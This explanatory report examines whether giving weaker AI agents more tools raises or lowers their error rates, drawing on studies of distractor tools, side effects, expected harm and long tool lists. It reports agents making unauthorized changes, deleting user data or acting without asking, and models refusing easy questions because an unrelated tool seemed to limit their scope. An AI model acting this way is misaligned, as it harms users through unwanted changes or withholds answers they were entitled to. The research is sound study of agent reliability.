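# Does giving weaker AI models more tools raise or lower the risk of agent errors?

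## What does it mean to give a model more tools, and what counts as an error?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result until it stops. It acts through tools, which are functions that search the web, edit a file, send an email or make a payment. The tools an agent can call in a given task are its tool set, or action space. Without tools, a model can only produce text. Each new tool may let the agent finish more tasks, but it also makes new mistakes possible. Which effect is larger, and whether this differs between weaker and stronger models, depends on the kind of tool and on how one counts mistakes.

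### One turn of an agent

An email assistant might have two tools, one that reads the mailbox and one that writes drafts. Suppose a user asks it to reply to the plumber's invoice. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits. The scaffold first assembles a prompt that contains the user's request and each tool's name, description and list of parameters.

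In the process described in Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, the model next writes a call, a short piece of structured text with a tool's name and the values for its parameters. In this example, the call might name the mailbox reader and give the search term "plumber". According to the guide, "the model never runs anything on its own." The scaffold reads the name and values, runs the function, and puts the result into the next prompt along with everything that came before. The model now has the invoice in its prompt and can write a second call, this time to the drafting tool. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a call, or when it reaches a limit.

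Tool descriptions are ordinary text in the prompt, so even a tool that the agent never calls changes what the model reads. In Anthropic's published template, they come before the developer's instructions. On each turn the model either calls a tool or answers directly, and it calls one when the request matches that tool's description, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*. The model never sees the tool's code, so if two descriptions sound alike, or one is misleading, it has little else to judge by until a result comes back. The scaffold executes every call, so its owner can leave a tool out or refuse a call, whatever the model writes.

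The Model Context Protocol (2024) is an open standard for bundling tools into a server, a program that gives every connected agent each tool's name, description and parameters. Developers download the protocol's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to its July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### Which models are weaker

A model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) is a poor guide to how weak it is. In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran 27 models on 191 long tasks in one scaffold with the same 27 tools. Kimi-K3 and the newer Kimi-K3.1-Pro both have 2.8 trillion parameters, but on the 43 tasks that required the agent to work out a strategy, Kimi-K3 solved 34.9% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 65.1%. For the nine models with published sizes, the team also predicted each model's accuracy from its size, using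 a line fitted to the other eight. Size accounted for about 43% of the variation in accuracy.

Which of two models does better can even depend on the task or the tools. In the same tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 on routine work, 77.7% to 66.9%, but lost on strategy tasks, 25.6% to 41.9%. In *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026), models had to find the places in a code base that needed changing. With only basic text search and file reading, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored about the same, 0.282 and 0.289 out of 1. With a fuller set of search tools, Qwen3-14B led 0.354 to 0.314. Training matters too. The model in *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) has only 350 million parameters, but after training aimed at tool calls it beat much larger models on one benchmark. According to the paper, the skill may not carry over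 to other tools.

A weaker model here is one that scores lower on the kind of task in question, with the scaffold held fixed. It is usually, but not always, smaller or older. The term does not describe how safe the model is. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) compared how four safety benchmarks ranked twelve models. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. If safety benchmarks don't agree on which model is safer, we can't expect to learn that from a task score.

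### Failures, side effects and severity

The simplest measure of errors is the failure rate, the share of runs in which the agent does not complete the task correctly. Most benchmarks report this or the success rate, but both are incomplete measures of error.

One kind of error is the side effect, a change the agent makes to something that should have stayed as it was. A run can reach its goal and still have side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often this happens with 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. For each task, the researchers recorded the result the user wanted and the changes the user had authorized, and a program compared each change the agent made with the authorized ones. Of the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorized change.

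That figure includes 45 tasks with deliberately ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward Alice's email when Alice had sent two with the same subject. The agent should have asked which one was meant, but these tasks had no goal to check, so every run counted as a success, even when the agent guessed. Without these tasks, the share falls to 4.1%. The difference between models is more robust. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal about equally often, in 88.1% and 87.6% of runs, but made unauthorized changes in 7.5% and 23.9%, a difference that a buyer comparing only success rates would miss. Much of that gap comes from guessing on the ambiguous tasks, but without them GPT-5.4 still made unauthorized changes in about 3 of 156 runs, and DeepSeek V3.2 in about 20 of 156.

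Side effects also arise when an agent tries to repair its own half-finished work. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied runs in which a block of code failed after some of its changes had taken effect. They estimate that the recovery did harm in about a quarter of these cases. In two thirds of the harmful recoveries, the agent did something twice. In the rest, it deleted the user's data or made a new wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product.

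A failure rate also misses severity, which is how much damage a failure does and whether anyone can undo it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files. Li and colleagues observe that a filter can catch a chatbot's bad sentence before anyone reads it, but no similar safeguard works on an email that an agent has already sent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, with most doing little damage and a few being catastrophic. Counting side effects does not capture severity either, because an extra comment on an internal ticket and a confidential file sent to a stranger each count once. *Task Success Is Not Enough* records whether an unauthorized change was visible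 outside the workspace, which was so in half of the runs that had one, but it does not try to grade the damage.

Expected harm puts frequency and severity together. List the kinds of failure that can occur in a run, side effects in otherwise successful runs included. Give kind *k* a probability p_k and a severity s_k. Then

**expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ**

If each bad run falls under exactly one kind, this sum equals the probability that a run goes wrong times the average severity of the runs that do. Rabanser and colleagues base their safety score on this product, which they take from a 1981 paper on risk by Kaplan and Garrick. A known weakness of the formula is that the sum can look small even when it includes a rare disaster, so anyone who uses it should look at the largest severities separately.

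### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. The email assistant from above, which has only read and draft tools, fails on 30% of requests, either because the user wants it to send a message or delete an old thread, which it can't do, or because it writes a bad draft. The user loses only two minutes per failure, because the assistant hasn't sent or deleted anything.

The assistant's owner then adds a send tool and a delete tool. The assistant can now finish many of the requests it couldn't complete before, and its failure rate falls from 30% to 15%, but the failures are no longer all of the same kind.

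| Tool set | Failure | Share of requests | Minutes to put right | Expected harm per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, draft | Bad or missing result | 30% | 2 | 0.60 |
| Read, draft, send, delete | Bad or missing result | 12% | 2 | 0.24 |
| | Message sent to the wrong person | 2% | 60 | 1.20 |
| | Wrong message deleted for good | 1% | 300 | 3.00 |
| | All failures | 15% | | 4.44 |

The assistant fails half as often, but its expected harm is more than seven times as high. Two thirds of that harm comes from an event that happens once in a hundred requests, so a test with 50 requests could easily miss it.

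How severe a failure is depends on the environment as much as on the model. If the user could restore deleted mail from a bin in two minutes, the last kind of failure would add 0.02 minutes instead of 3.00, and the total would drop to 1.46 minutes. That is still more than twice the original figure, because a sent message is harder to recall.

Expected harm also leaves out the benefits of the new tools. With them, the agent completes 15 more requests in every hundred, but expected harm rises by 3.84 minutes per request. The benefit therefore matches or outweighs the added harm if an extra completed request saves the user about 26 minutes or more. That seems unlikely for a two-line reply but may be easy to reach for a long negotiation.

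Now suppose a stronger model makes each of these errors half as often. Adding the tools raises its expected harm from 0.30 to 2.22 minutes. This increase is half as large as the weaker model's in absolute terms, but the same in proportion. The proportional increase would be smaller for the stronger model only if greater competence cut severe errors by a larger percentage than mild ones. Whether it does is an empirical question that a comparison of overall failure rates cannot settle.

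### Three meanings of "more tools"

Giving a model more tools can mean adding any of three kinds of tool. Suppose a user tells an assistant to send Dana the March figures, and the assistant has only read and draft tools. A send tool would be a **needed tool**, because the assistant can't send the message with the tools it has. A currency converter would be an **unneeded tool**, which experimenters call a distractor, because it is of no use for this request. A tool that administers the whole company's mail system could also send the message, but it has **more privilege than the task requires**. Privilege is how much a tool can read, change or bypass, and the old security rule of least privilege holds that an agent should have and use no more of it than its task requires.

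These labels depend on the task. The delete tool is needed when the user asks to delete a message and unneeded when the user asks for a summary. It is more powerful than necessary when the user only wants a message out of sight and an archive tool is available. A tool set that suits some requests can therefore be wrong for others.

Each change affects errors in a different way, and researchers who study one usually hold the others constant. Bellam studied needed tools, in this case search tools that supplied facts about the code that a model might otherwise not have found. A control condition, in which tools with the same names and output format returned random code, showed that the benefit came from the information. All of the tools were read-only, so an agent that misused them could waste time or name the wrong function but could not damage anything. The results therefore have no bearing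 on the severity of errors.

An unneeded tool gives the model no useful information, but it still changes the prompt. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 easy questions, first with no tool and then with one related tool that could not answer the question. For example, they paired a question about which planet is closest to the Sun with a tool for current astronomical data. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Often the model had not called the tool, but had replied that it could only help with the tool's subject. The size of the drop did not depend on the model's size or general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about a third of its correct answers, while the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B lost hardly any. These errors leave the user without a correct answer, but nobody has to undo anything.

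Giving an agent more privilege than a task needs can make its errors more harmful without making them more frequent. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar question that an agent can answer with either a narrow calendar reader or a workspace-wide tool that also opens emails and files. In the paper's experiments, every available tool is sufficient for the task, so the results show which one the agent picks but cannot show whether extra tools help it succeed.

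A result about one of these changes therefore transfers badly to the others. Someone who took Bellam's gains as proof that small models benefit from "more tools" might connect fifty irrelevant ones and lose accuracy. Reading the astronomy result as a case against tools might lead someone to withhold the search function that the task depends on. And even if both studies are right, adding a single delete tool could make the agent far more dangerous.

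Outside the laboratory, the changes tend to arrive together. An email server built on the Model Context Protocol might add tools for reading, sending, labelling and deleting mail and for setting forwarding rules all at once, though a given request needs only one or two of them. In the Microsoft Research talk *Tool-space Interference*, Easterbrook and Payne add that users can now attach such servers to a finished agent, so its developers no longer control or test the whole combination. They use "tool-space interference" to describe cases in which a tool that is reasonable by itself lowers the agent's performance on the whole task. Connecting a server therefore brings some mixture of new ability, distraction and higher stakes. Comparing failure rates before and after would combine the first two effects into a single number and leave out the third.

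## When do extra tools make a weaker model more accurate?

A tool the agent needs can lower its failure rate by supplying information the model lacks, such as the contents of a file, by giving an exact result where the model would otherwise estimate, or by checking an answer the model has written. The tool helps only if the model calls it, calls it correctly and uses the result. A weaker model often has more to gain from a tool, but it can fail at any of those steps.

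### What a tool adds in principle

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that a code interpreter enlarges the set of solutions a language model can reach. Their main example is a task that requires the output of a random function, which turns each input into an unpredictable string of m bits. A model that can call the function gets the string, while one that can't has to guess and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ, or about one in a million for 20 bits. They also prove that, for any limit on the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), some problems take too many tokens to work through in text but few enough to solve with a program. For example, a program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, while checking them in text takes at least one step per number.

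The proof also requires that adding a tool removes none of the model's old solutions, which it justifies on the grounds that the model can always decline to call the tool. But this shows only that the old solutions keep a probability above zero. They could still become less likely, since a real model may call a tool when it should have simply answered.

In Lin and Xu's test, Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, learned to use Python and then tried 512 hard mathematics problems 256 times each. It solved 15.4% of the problems with Python but not in text alone, and 1.8% in text alone but not with Python. Python added about nine points even on the most abstract problems, where there is little to calculate. In some solutions the model used code to test a conjecture before trying to prove it. But a problem counted as solved if any of the 256 attempts succeeded, so these figures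 don't show that the model is reliable enough to be a useful agent.

*T1* (2025) has a similar theorem about checking whether statements of the form a + b = c are true. Without a tool, the amount of information a model has to memorise grows with the cube of the range of numbers, and a tool that checks sums removes the need to memorise any of it. The result is close to a truism, since the tool does the checking, but it explains why checking tools suit small models, which have less room to memorise facts.

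Only some tools expand what a model can compute. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) treats a model with B bits of internal memory as a machine with at most 2ᴮ states. If a tool also has a fixed number of states, a larger machine of the same kind could do everything the model and tool do together. But a single tape of unlimited length that the model can read and write is enough for any computation a computer can do. The theorem covers recurrent models, while most current agents run on transformers, a different design.

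### A test with placebo tools

In a code search study, Bellam tested whether small models benefit from tools in practice, and whether the benefit comes from what the tools return. Bellam fixed the hypotheses, statistical tests and success criteria before drawing the test tasks. The public registration came after the main runs had finished, but before anyone had read the results.

The study tested nine open models, six Qwen3 and three Gemma 4, on 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with known fixes. The agent read an issue, explored the code for up to 30 turns and submitted a ranked list of places to change. A run scored 1 if the first ten entries covered every function the real fix changed, and 0 otherwise. The basic tools searched text, read files and listed folders. The full set added a semantic search, which finds code by meaning, and two tools that look up functions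 and follow the links between them. Each model tried each task five times with each tool set.

In the placebo condition, the three added tools returned random code. If simply having more tools made the agents search harder, the placebo would help too.

| Model (B = billion parameters) | Basic tools | Full set | Gain from full set | Change with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.013 | 0.072 | +0.058 | −0.001 |
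| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.089 | 0.166 | +0.077 | −0.020 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.114 | 0.214 | +0.101 | +0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.157 | 0.225 | +0.068 | +0.011 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.282 | 0.354 | +0.073 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.289 | 0.314 | +0.026 (not significant) | +0.004 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.146 | 0.226 | +0.081 | −0.044 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.188 | 0.254 | +0.066 | +0.011 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.216 | 0.227 | +0.012 (not significant) | −0.001 |

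The full set of tools helped every Qwen3 model up to 14B and the two smaller Gemma models. Qwen3-32B's gain narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma 4 12B submitted no answer in more than half of its runs, so its result is weak evidence about the tools' effect. The gains were modest in absolute terms. Qwen3-4B nearly doubled its score but still failed in almost four out of five runs.

The placebo tools, which returned random code, made no difference for most models. Eight of the nine models did better with the real tools than with the placebo, so the gain came from the information the real tools returned. Two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 4 E2B, did worse with the placebo than with no added tools. The random code seems to have displaced useful searching in their runs, since the correct functions appeared less often in the tool output.

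Most of the benefit came from the semantic search. Qwen3-1.7B gained 0.100 with that tool alone and 0.077 with the full set, which suggests the other two tools reduced the gain. The search runs on a separate small model, so part of the agent's gain comes from a second model's knowledge.

Bellam also tested whether a small model with the full set of tools could replace a large one with only the basic tools. On 1,250 tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 0.046 lower than Qwen3-32B. The registered criterion allowed a shortfall of up to 0.05, but the margin of error reached 0.060, so the small model failed the test. The shortfall also depended on the prompt's wording. On the 500 main tasks, it was 0.074 with the main prompt, and 0.043 and 0.004 with two paraphrases.

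Small models often wrote locations that did not exist, and the added tools printed correct names that a model could copy, which may explain part of the gain. With the tools, the share of Qwen3-4B's runs with at least one valid location rose from 44% to 83%. Among runs with a valid location, most of the Qwen3 gains shrink to between 0.01 and 0.03 and are no longer significant. Copying cannot be the whole explanation, because the placebo tools printed names in the same format and did not help. When Bellam counted only whether the agent had found the right files, all nine models gained, Qwen3-4B by 0.182 and Qwen3-32B by 0.024.

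### Being shown an answer and using it

The largest Qwen3 model gained least because it already found most of the code with the basic tools. With those tools, every correct function appeared in the tool output in 27% of runs for Qwen3-1.7B, 37% for Qwen3-4B and 63% for Qwen3-32B. The full set of tools raised these shares to 51%, 61% and 70%.

A model may see the correct code without submitting it, so Bellam ran a further experiment, planned after the main results were known. Before the agent's first turn, the scaffold ran one text search whose ten lines of output included the correct functions. In a control condition, all ten lines were wrong. Being shown the answer raised the score by 0.069 for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.164 for Qwen3-4B and 0.214 for Qwen3-32B. The larger models would have found the code more often anyway, so a fairer measure is how often a model uses an answer it would not otherwise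 have seen. That rate was about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 respectively. A single line of search output is an artificial case, and the rates for other tools could differ.

Bellam then looked inside the models to find where the answer gets lost. At all three sizes, information from the correct line reached the point in the network where the model selects its output. But the 1.7B model favoured the correct location over a wrong one on only 72% of tasks, compared with 93% at 4B and 99.6% at 32B.

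Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, found the same weakness in question answering. Models with up to 7 billion parameters received a passage that always contained the answer. On questions they could not answer alone, the 7B model was right 14.6% of the time and the 1.5B model 10.0%. With the passage, the 7B model also got 41.6% of the questions it had answered correctly without help wrong. The scoring counted a correct answer as wrong if it appeared in a long sentence. Pandey estimates that more lenient scoring would raise the 14.6% to about 21%, which is still very low given that the passage contained the answer.

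How much a tool adds depends on how often the agent would have succeeded without it. Model size is only one factor in that success rate, so stronger models do not always gain less. In Bellam's study, when the agents had only a plain command line for searching, Qwen3-32B came across the correct code about half as often as before, and adding the same tools then raised its score by 0.102 instead of 0.026. Qwen3-4B gained 0.128. When Qwen3-4B could reason at length before each action, its gain from the tools fell by half.

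### When calling the tool costs more than it gives

*Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that giving a weak model a calculator made it less accurate at arithmetic. The study gave three models primary-school word problems, most of them padded with irrelevant sentences, and added the parts of tool use one at a time. The models first reasoned in text, then got a prompt written in the style of tool use but no tool, then made calls that returned nothing useful, and finally used a working calculator.

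| Correct answers (%) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Tool-style prompt, no tool | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Tool calls with useless results | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Tool calls with real results | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

The differences between rows add up to the total effect. For Qwen3-4B, the prompt format lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, the calling procedure lowered it by 54.2 and the real results raised it by 21.4, for a net loss of 33.4 points. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues call the accuracy lost to the calling procedure itself, before any gain from the tool's results, the "tool-use tax". Qwen3-4B also did worse with the calculator on clean problems, scoring 51.2% with it and 91.0% without, so the padding did not cause the net loss. The calculator helped with few problems that the model couldn't already solve. Of the problems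 that Qwen3-4B got right using the calling procedure only when the results were real, it had already solved 89.6% in text.

The experiment's rules explain part of the drop in accuracy. The prompt required the models to call the calculator first, use it for all arithmetic, and not calculate in their heads. A model that gets a useless result can't finish without breaking these rules, so the third row probably overstates how much calling a tool lowers accuracy by itself. The text-only prompt also required step-by-step working before the answer, while the tool prompt required only a brief explanation after it. And the models made fewer than 1.5 calls per problem on average, often too few to complete the calculation. Adding a small classifier that sent the agent back for another step if its answer looked premature raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1% on held-out problems. Accuracy reached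 74.9% when the agent also had to reason in words before calculating again, but this was still lower than without a calculator.

Tools can therefore lower accuracy, most clearly when a model must use one for something it can already do without it. The same three models lost only 0.6 to 2.5 points on questions that required combining facts from several passages, where the tools searched the text. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) reports a related pattern in two agents trained to use tools on images. They made many of their tool calls on problems they could already solve, and there was little sign that tools consistently widened the set of problems they solved.

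The agent framework can affect a model's accuracy more than access to a calculator does. *EffGen* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 models on competition mathematics, alone and with tools in four agent frameworks. The 7B model scored 65.8% alone, 66.8% in the EffGen framework, 41.2% in LangChain and 16.2% in Smolagents. The smallest model gained the most in EffGen, with the 1.5B model rising from 28.6% to 36.0% and the 32B model from 73.0% to 75.4%. EffGen's developers ran this comparison, so its first place deserves some caution. Even so, the 7B model's scores on the same problems differed by 50 points between frameworks, so a model's size and access to a calculator are not enough to predict its accuracy.

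Whether tools help also depends on a model's training. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) tested three models of 20 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics with and without tools. With tools, the coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B gained 10.5 points and GPT-OSS-20B gained 4.0, but the general-purpose Qwen3-30B lost 4.1. It wrote 31% less reasoning with tools and may have skipped steps it needed.

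### When the model cannot do the work itself

A tool is more likely to make a model more accurate when the model can't do the task without it. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 200 multiple-choice questions whose answers come from a simulator of water chemistry. Without the simulator, the models scored between 27% and 42%, not far above guessing, and longer reasoning raised or lowered their scores by at most eight points. With the simulator, five of the six scored 15 to 41.5 points higher than the better of their two scores without it.

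The exception was Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which fell from 40.5% without the simulator to 23.5% with it. In this version of the test, the simulator returned a table of contents, and the agent had to open the right sections itself. Gemini often used up its 24 steps before answering. When the scaffold put the simulator's output straight into the prompt, Gemini scored 47.0%, higher than it had without the simulator. Its score without the simulator was about as high as the best of the others, so nobody could have predicted the failure from that score.

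The five models that improved with the simulator each got between 10 and 32 questions wrong that they had answered correctly without it. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues take this as evidence that tools always make a model lose some correct answers while gaining others. But some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, because the questions had four options and the models' original scores were low.

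A tool can also provide expertise that a weak model lacks. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked four models to find which part of an online service had caused a failure, in 375 cases. In one condition, the agent had only Python and had to write its own analysis. In the others, it had ready-made tools instead of Python. The first set of tools only fetched data, the second also analysed the data for anomalies, and the third also proposed which part was at fault.

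| Correct part named first (%) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python only | 14.8 | 39.6 | 35.6 | 85.4 |
| Data tools | 29.3 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 52.7 |
| Data and analysis tools | 59.6 | 49.9 | 63.9 | 64.0 |
| Data, analysis and diagnosis tools | 45.7 | 54.0 | 69.2 | 78.0 |

Analysis tools raised Qwen3-8B's score from 14.8% to 59.6%, well above the scores of two much larger models using Python. Unlike in Bellam's comparison, a small model with good tools beat larger ones without them. This is probably because the analysis tools did the difficult part of the job, whereas a code search tool leaves the agent to recognise the right function among the results. Qwen3.7-Plus, the strongest of the four models, did best with Python because it could write a better analysis than the ready-made tools offered.

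The last row shows the limits of delegation. Qwen3-8B lost 13.9 points when it received the diagnosis tools, though it called one in only 0.8% of its runs. Its own search became longer and included more malformed calls. The harm resembles that from tools a task does not need, even though these tools would have been useful. Qwen3-32B called the diagnosis tools but overrode nearly a third of the correct diagnoses, the same failure to use a good answer that Bellam and Pandey observed.

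Small changes in the prompt can determine whether a weaker model calls a tool at all. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) measured how often models called a tool under different wordings of the same request. On questions about molecules, the rate for Qwen3-8B varied by 43 percentage points, while the rate for Qwen3 models of 14B and above barely changed. Larger models can also be sensitive to wording, however. The rate for Qwen2.5-72B, an older and larger model, varied by 97 points or more on all three kinds of task. A developer who tests only one wording may therefore measure a benefit or loss from tools that disappears when the prompt is next edited.

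Nearly all of these experiments used tools that only search, read or compute, so a gain in accuracy does not mean that the same model would be safe with tools that change things. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that small open models with tools that change things delete without asking and repeat changes they have already made, errors that an accuracy score for a search tool or a calculator cannot detect.

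## What happens as the tool list grows, and does cutting it help?

Agents usually make more errors as unneeded tools are added to their list. The size of this effect varies widely, and it is not always larger for weaker models. Cutting the list helps if every tool the task requires stays on it. If a required tool is removed, the agent may fail, and in several experiments this did more harm than the long list.

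### How unneeded tools cause errors

One cause is the length of the prompt. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more than 300 tools, many of them for simulated apps such as chat, shopping, flights and share trading. The tool descriptions came to about 30,000 tokens, while the best-scoring agent wrote about 900 tokens per task and received about 1,750 from its tools. The scaffold sends the descriptions again on every turn, so the model processes about 360,000 tokens of descriptions in a task with 11 tool calls.

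The content of the extra text seems to matter more than its length. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) took 11 existing tests and put a random document, a random chat, or a passage that resembled the question but didn't help answer it in front of each question. The closer the text was to the question in meaning, the lower the models' accuracy and the longer their reasoning. Longer distracting text did not lead to longer reasoning. Mixing several kinds of useless text did more damage than any one kind at the same total length. This evidence is indirect because the distractors were passages rather than tools. But tool descriptions are also text in the prompt, and the unneeded tools in an email agent's list tend to be about email, as its tasks are.

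The same study found that distracting text in the prompt can reverse the benefit of tools. Agents with tools such as a retriever and a calculator did better than the same models without tools when the prompt was clean, but worse when it contained distracting text. Lee and colleagues suggest that the agents treated the text as evidence, searched for more of the same, and carried early mistakes into later steps.

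A longer list also gives the model more chances to pick the wrong tool or overlook the right one. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 830 questions about databases. The prompt listed 3, 9, 27 or 81 functions, always including the ones that could answer the question. Every function was a database query, so a wrong one could look much like the right one. The counts below are for Gemini 2.0 Flash, calculated from the published percentages.

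| Functions listed | Failed questions | Never used the right function | Used only some, or in the wrong order | Used the right function incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 211 | 69 | 34 | 108 |
| 9 | 332 | 152 | 79 | 101 |
| 27 | 451 | 247 | 76 | 128 |
| 81 | 510 | 280 | 79 | 151 |

The agent failed on a quarter of the questions when it had 3 functions and on three fifths when it had 81. In about 70% of the additional failures, the agent never used the right function, even though it was in the prompt.

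The experiment was harder than ordinary tool use because in some runs the environment disabled the first suitable function the agent tried, so the agent had to find another way. The counts above probably come from those runs. Recovery was much harder with a long list: with 3 functions in the prompt, a disabled function barely lowered Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy, but with 81, its accuracy after such a failure was below 40%.

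### When one extra tool is enough

Some models treat a tool's subject as a limit on what they may answer. This explains much of the loss that Paturi and colleagues found when they added one related but useless tool to easy questions. The table gives their results by model, and the last column shows the results after they added an instruction about tools to the prompt.

| Model | Correct with no tool (%) | Correct with one unneeded tool (%) | Runs that called the tool (%) | Correct with tool and added instruction (%) |
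|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 93.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 83.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 95.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 97.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost three quarters of its correct answers while almost never calling the tool. In one case, it had correctly identified an anemometer, which measures wind, but once it had a weather tool, it answered the same question by saying it could only provide weather information. Flash-Lite would score very well on a test that checks only whether a model avoids calling irrelevant tools. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, called the tool in 76% of runs, and those calls probably caused many of its failures.

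Paturi and colleagues observe that the losses were largest where the tool's function came closest to the question. With a tool for definite integrals, the median model answered only 37% of questions about indefinite integrals. But the pattern has exceptions. A unit converter is just as close to questions like how many metres are in a kilometre, and the median on those was 91%.

The added instruction said in four sentences that tools are optional, that having them does not limit the model's general knowledge, and that the model should answer directly if no tool suits the question. This recovered most of the lost answers for four of the six models, but it also made some models less likely to use a tool when they should. The researchers had paired each question with another that needed the tool, such as a request for the current weather in Paris. On these paired questions, GPT-OSS 20B's rate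 of tool use fell from 94% to 72% and its correct answers from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. However, Llama and Flash-Lite improved so much that the average across the six models rose from 79.7% to 88.2%. The instruction is easy to add, so a developer could try it before removing any tools, provided the test includes questions that need them.

The effect can also change within a conversation. When the model had already used the tool once for a suitable question, it recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers it had lost, but got wrong 232 others that it had previously answered correctly. Each model saw each question only once per condition, so some of these changes may be due to chance. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

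### From ten tools to two thousand

Even picking a single tool becomes unreliable as the list grows. In *HumanMCP*, Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write requests for about 2,800 real tools from 308 Model Context Protocol servers. The requests imitated five kinds of user, from novices who describe a problem in everyday words to experts who name the tool. The tested model had to pick the one correct tool from among randomly chosen others.

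| Correct tool picked (%) | 10 tools | 50 tools | 100 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2 | 92.4 | 88.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97.8 | 91.9 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.4 | 93.6 | 88.2 |

The share of wrong picks rose from roughly 2% to 12%. Laddha and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with longer lists. It scored 87.4% with 500 tools, hardly worse than with 100, but only 65% with 2,000. These figures may overstate the harm somewhat, because the scoring accepted only the tool each request was written for, and another tool among those from hundreds of servers may do the same job. The test also didn't check whether the model would have called the chosen tool correctly.

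Accuracy on whole tasks falls too. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, built a test with ten kinds of request, most of which require a short chain of tool calls, such as looking up a price, fetching an exchange rate and doing a calculation. They then added invented tools that no request needed. With the full list in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 67.7% with 15 tools to 50.8% with 120, and Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 44.6% with 30 tools to 34.5% with 240. The tasks did not change, so the added tools caused the decline.

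Not every model declines this way. Li and colleagues tested four models on the same tasks while increasing the number of unneeded tools from zero to the full set. The success rates of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 fell markedly once the list passed 300 tools. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, largely maintained their success rates, which the researchers attribute to better handling of long prompts. Newer models may therefore be able to manage lists that are too long for older ones.

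### Do weaker models lose more?

Within a model family, weaker models usually lose more performance. Lee and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with their three kinds of distracting text. Larger models lost less, but most of the improvement came by 8 billion parameters, and the 14B and 32B models were nearly identical. In the experiment with one unneeded tool, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 76 percentage points, Flash 40 and Pro 34. When Zhang and colleagues removed unneeded tools from a list of 15, Qwen2.5-7B gained 13.3 points and Qwen2.5-14B only 3.8.

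The pattern does not hold across model families. GPT-OSS 20B lost 1.2 points when given the unneeded tool, while Llama 3.3 70B, with more than three times as many parameters, lost 56.8. In *Lost in the Noise*, misleading text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by 38.3% and gpt-oss-120b's by 30.3%, although Gemini scored higher on clean prompts. Among the smallest models in that study, Qwen3-4B lost 43.9% and an 8B model based on Llama lost 80.6%. The 80.6% figure overstates the Llama-based model's decline because the study averaged scores using the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. Much of the drop comes from one tool-use test, on which the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8.

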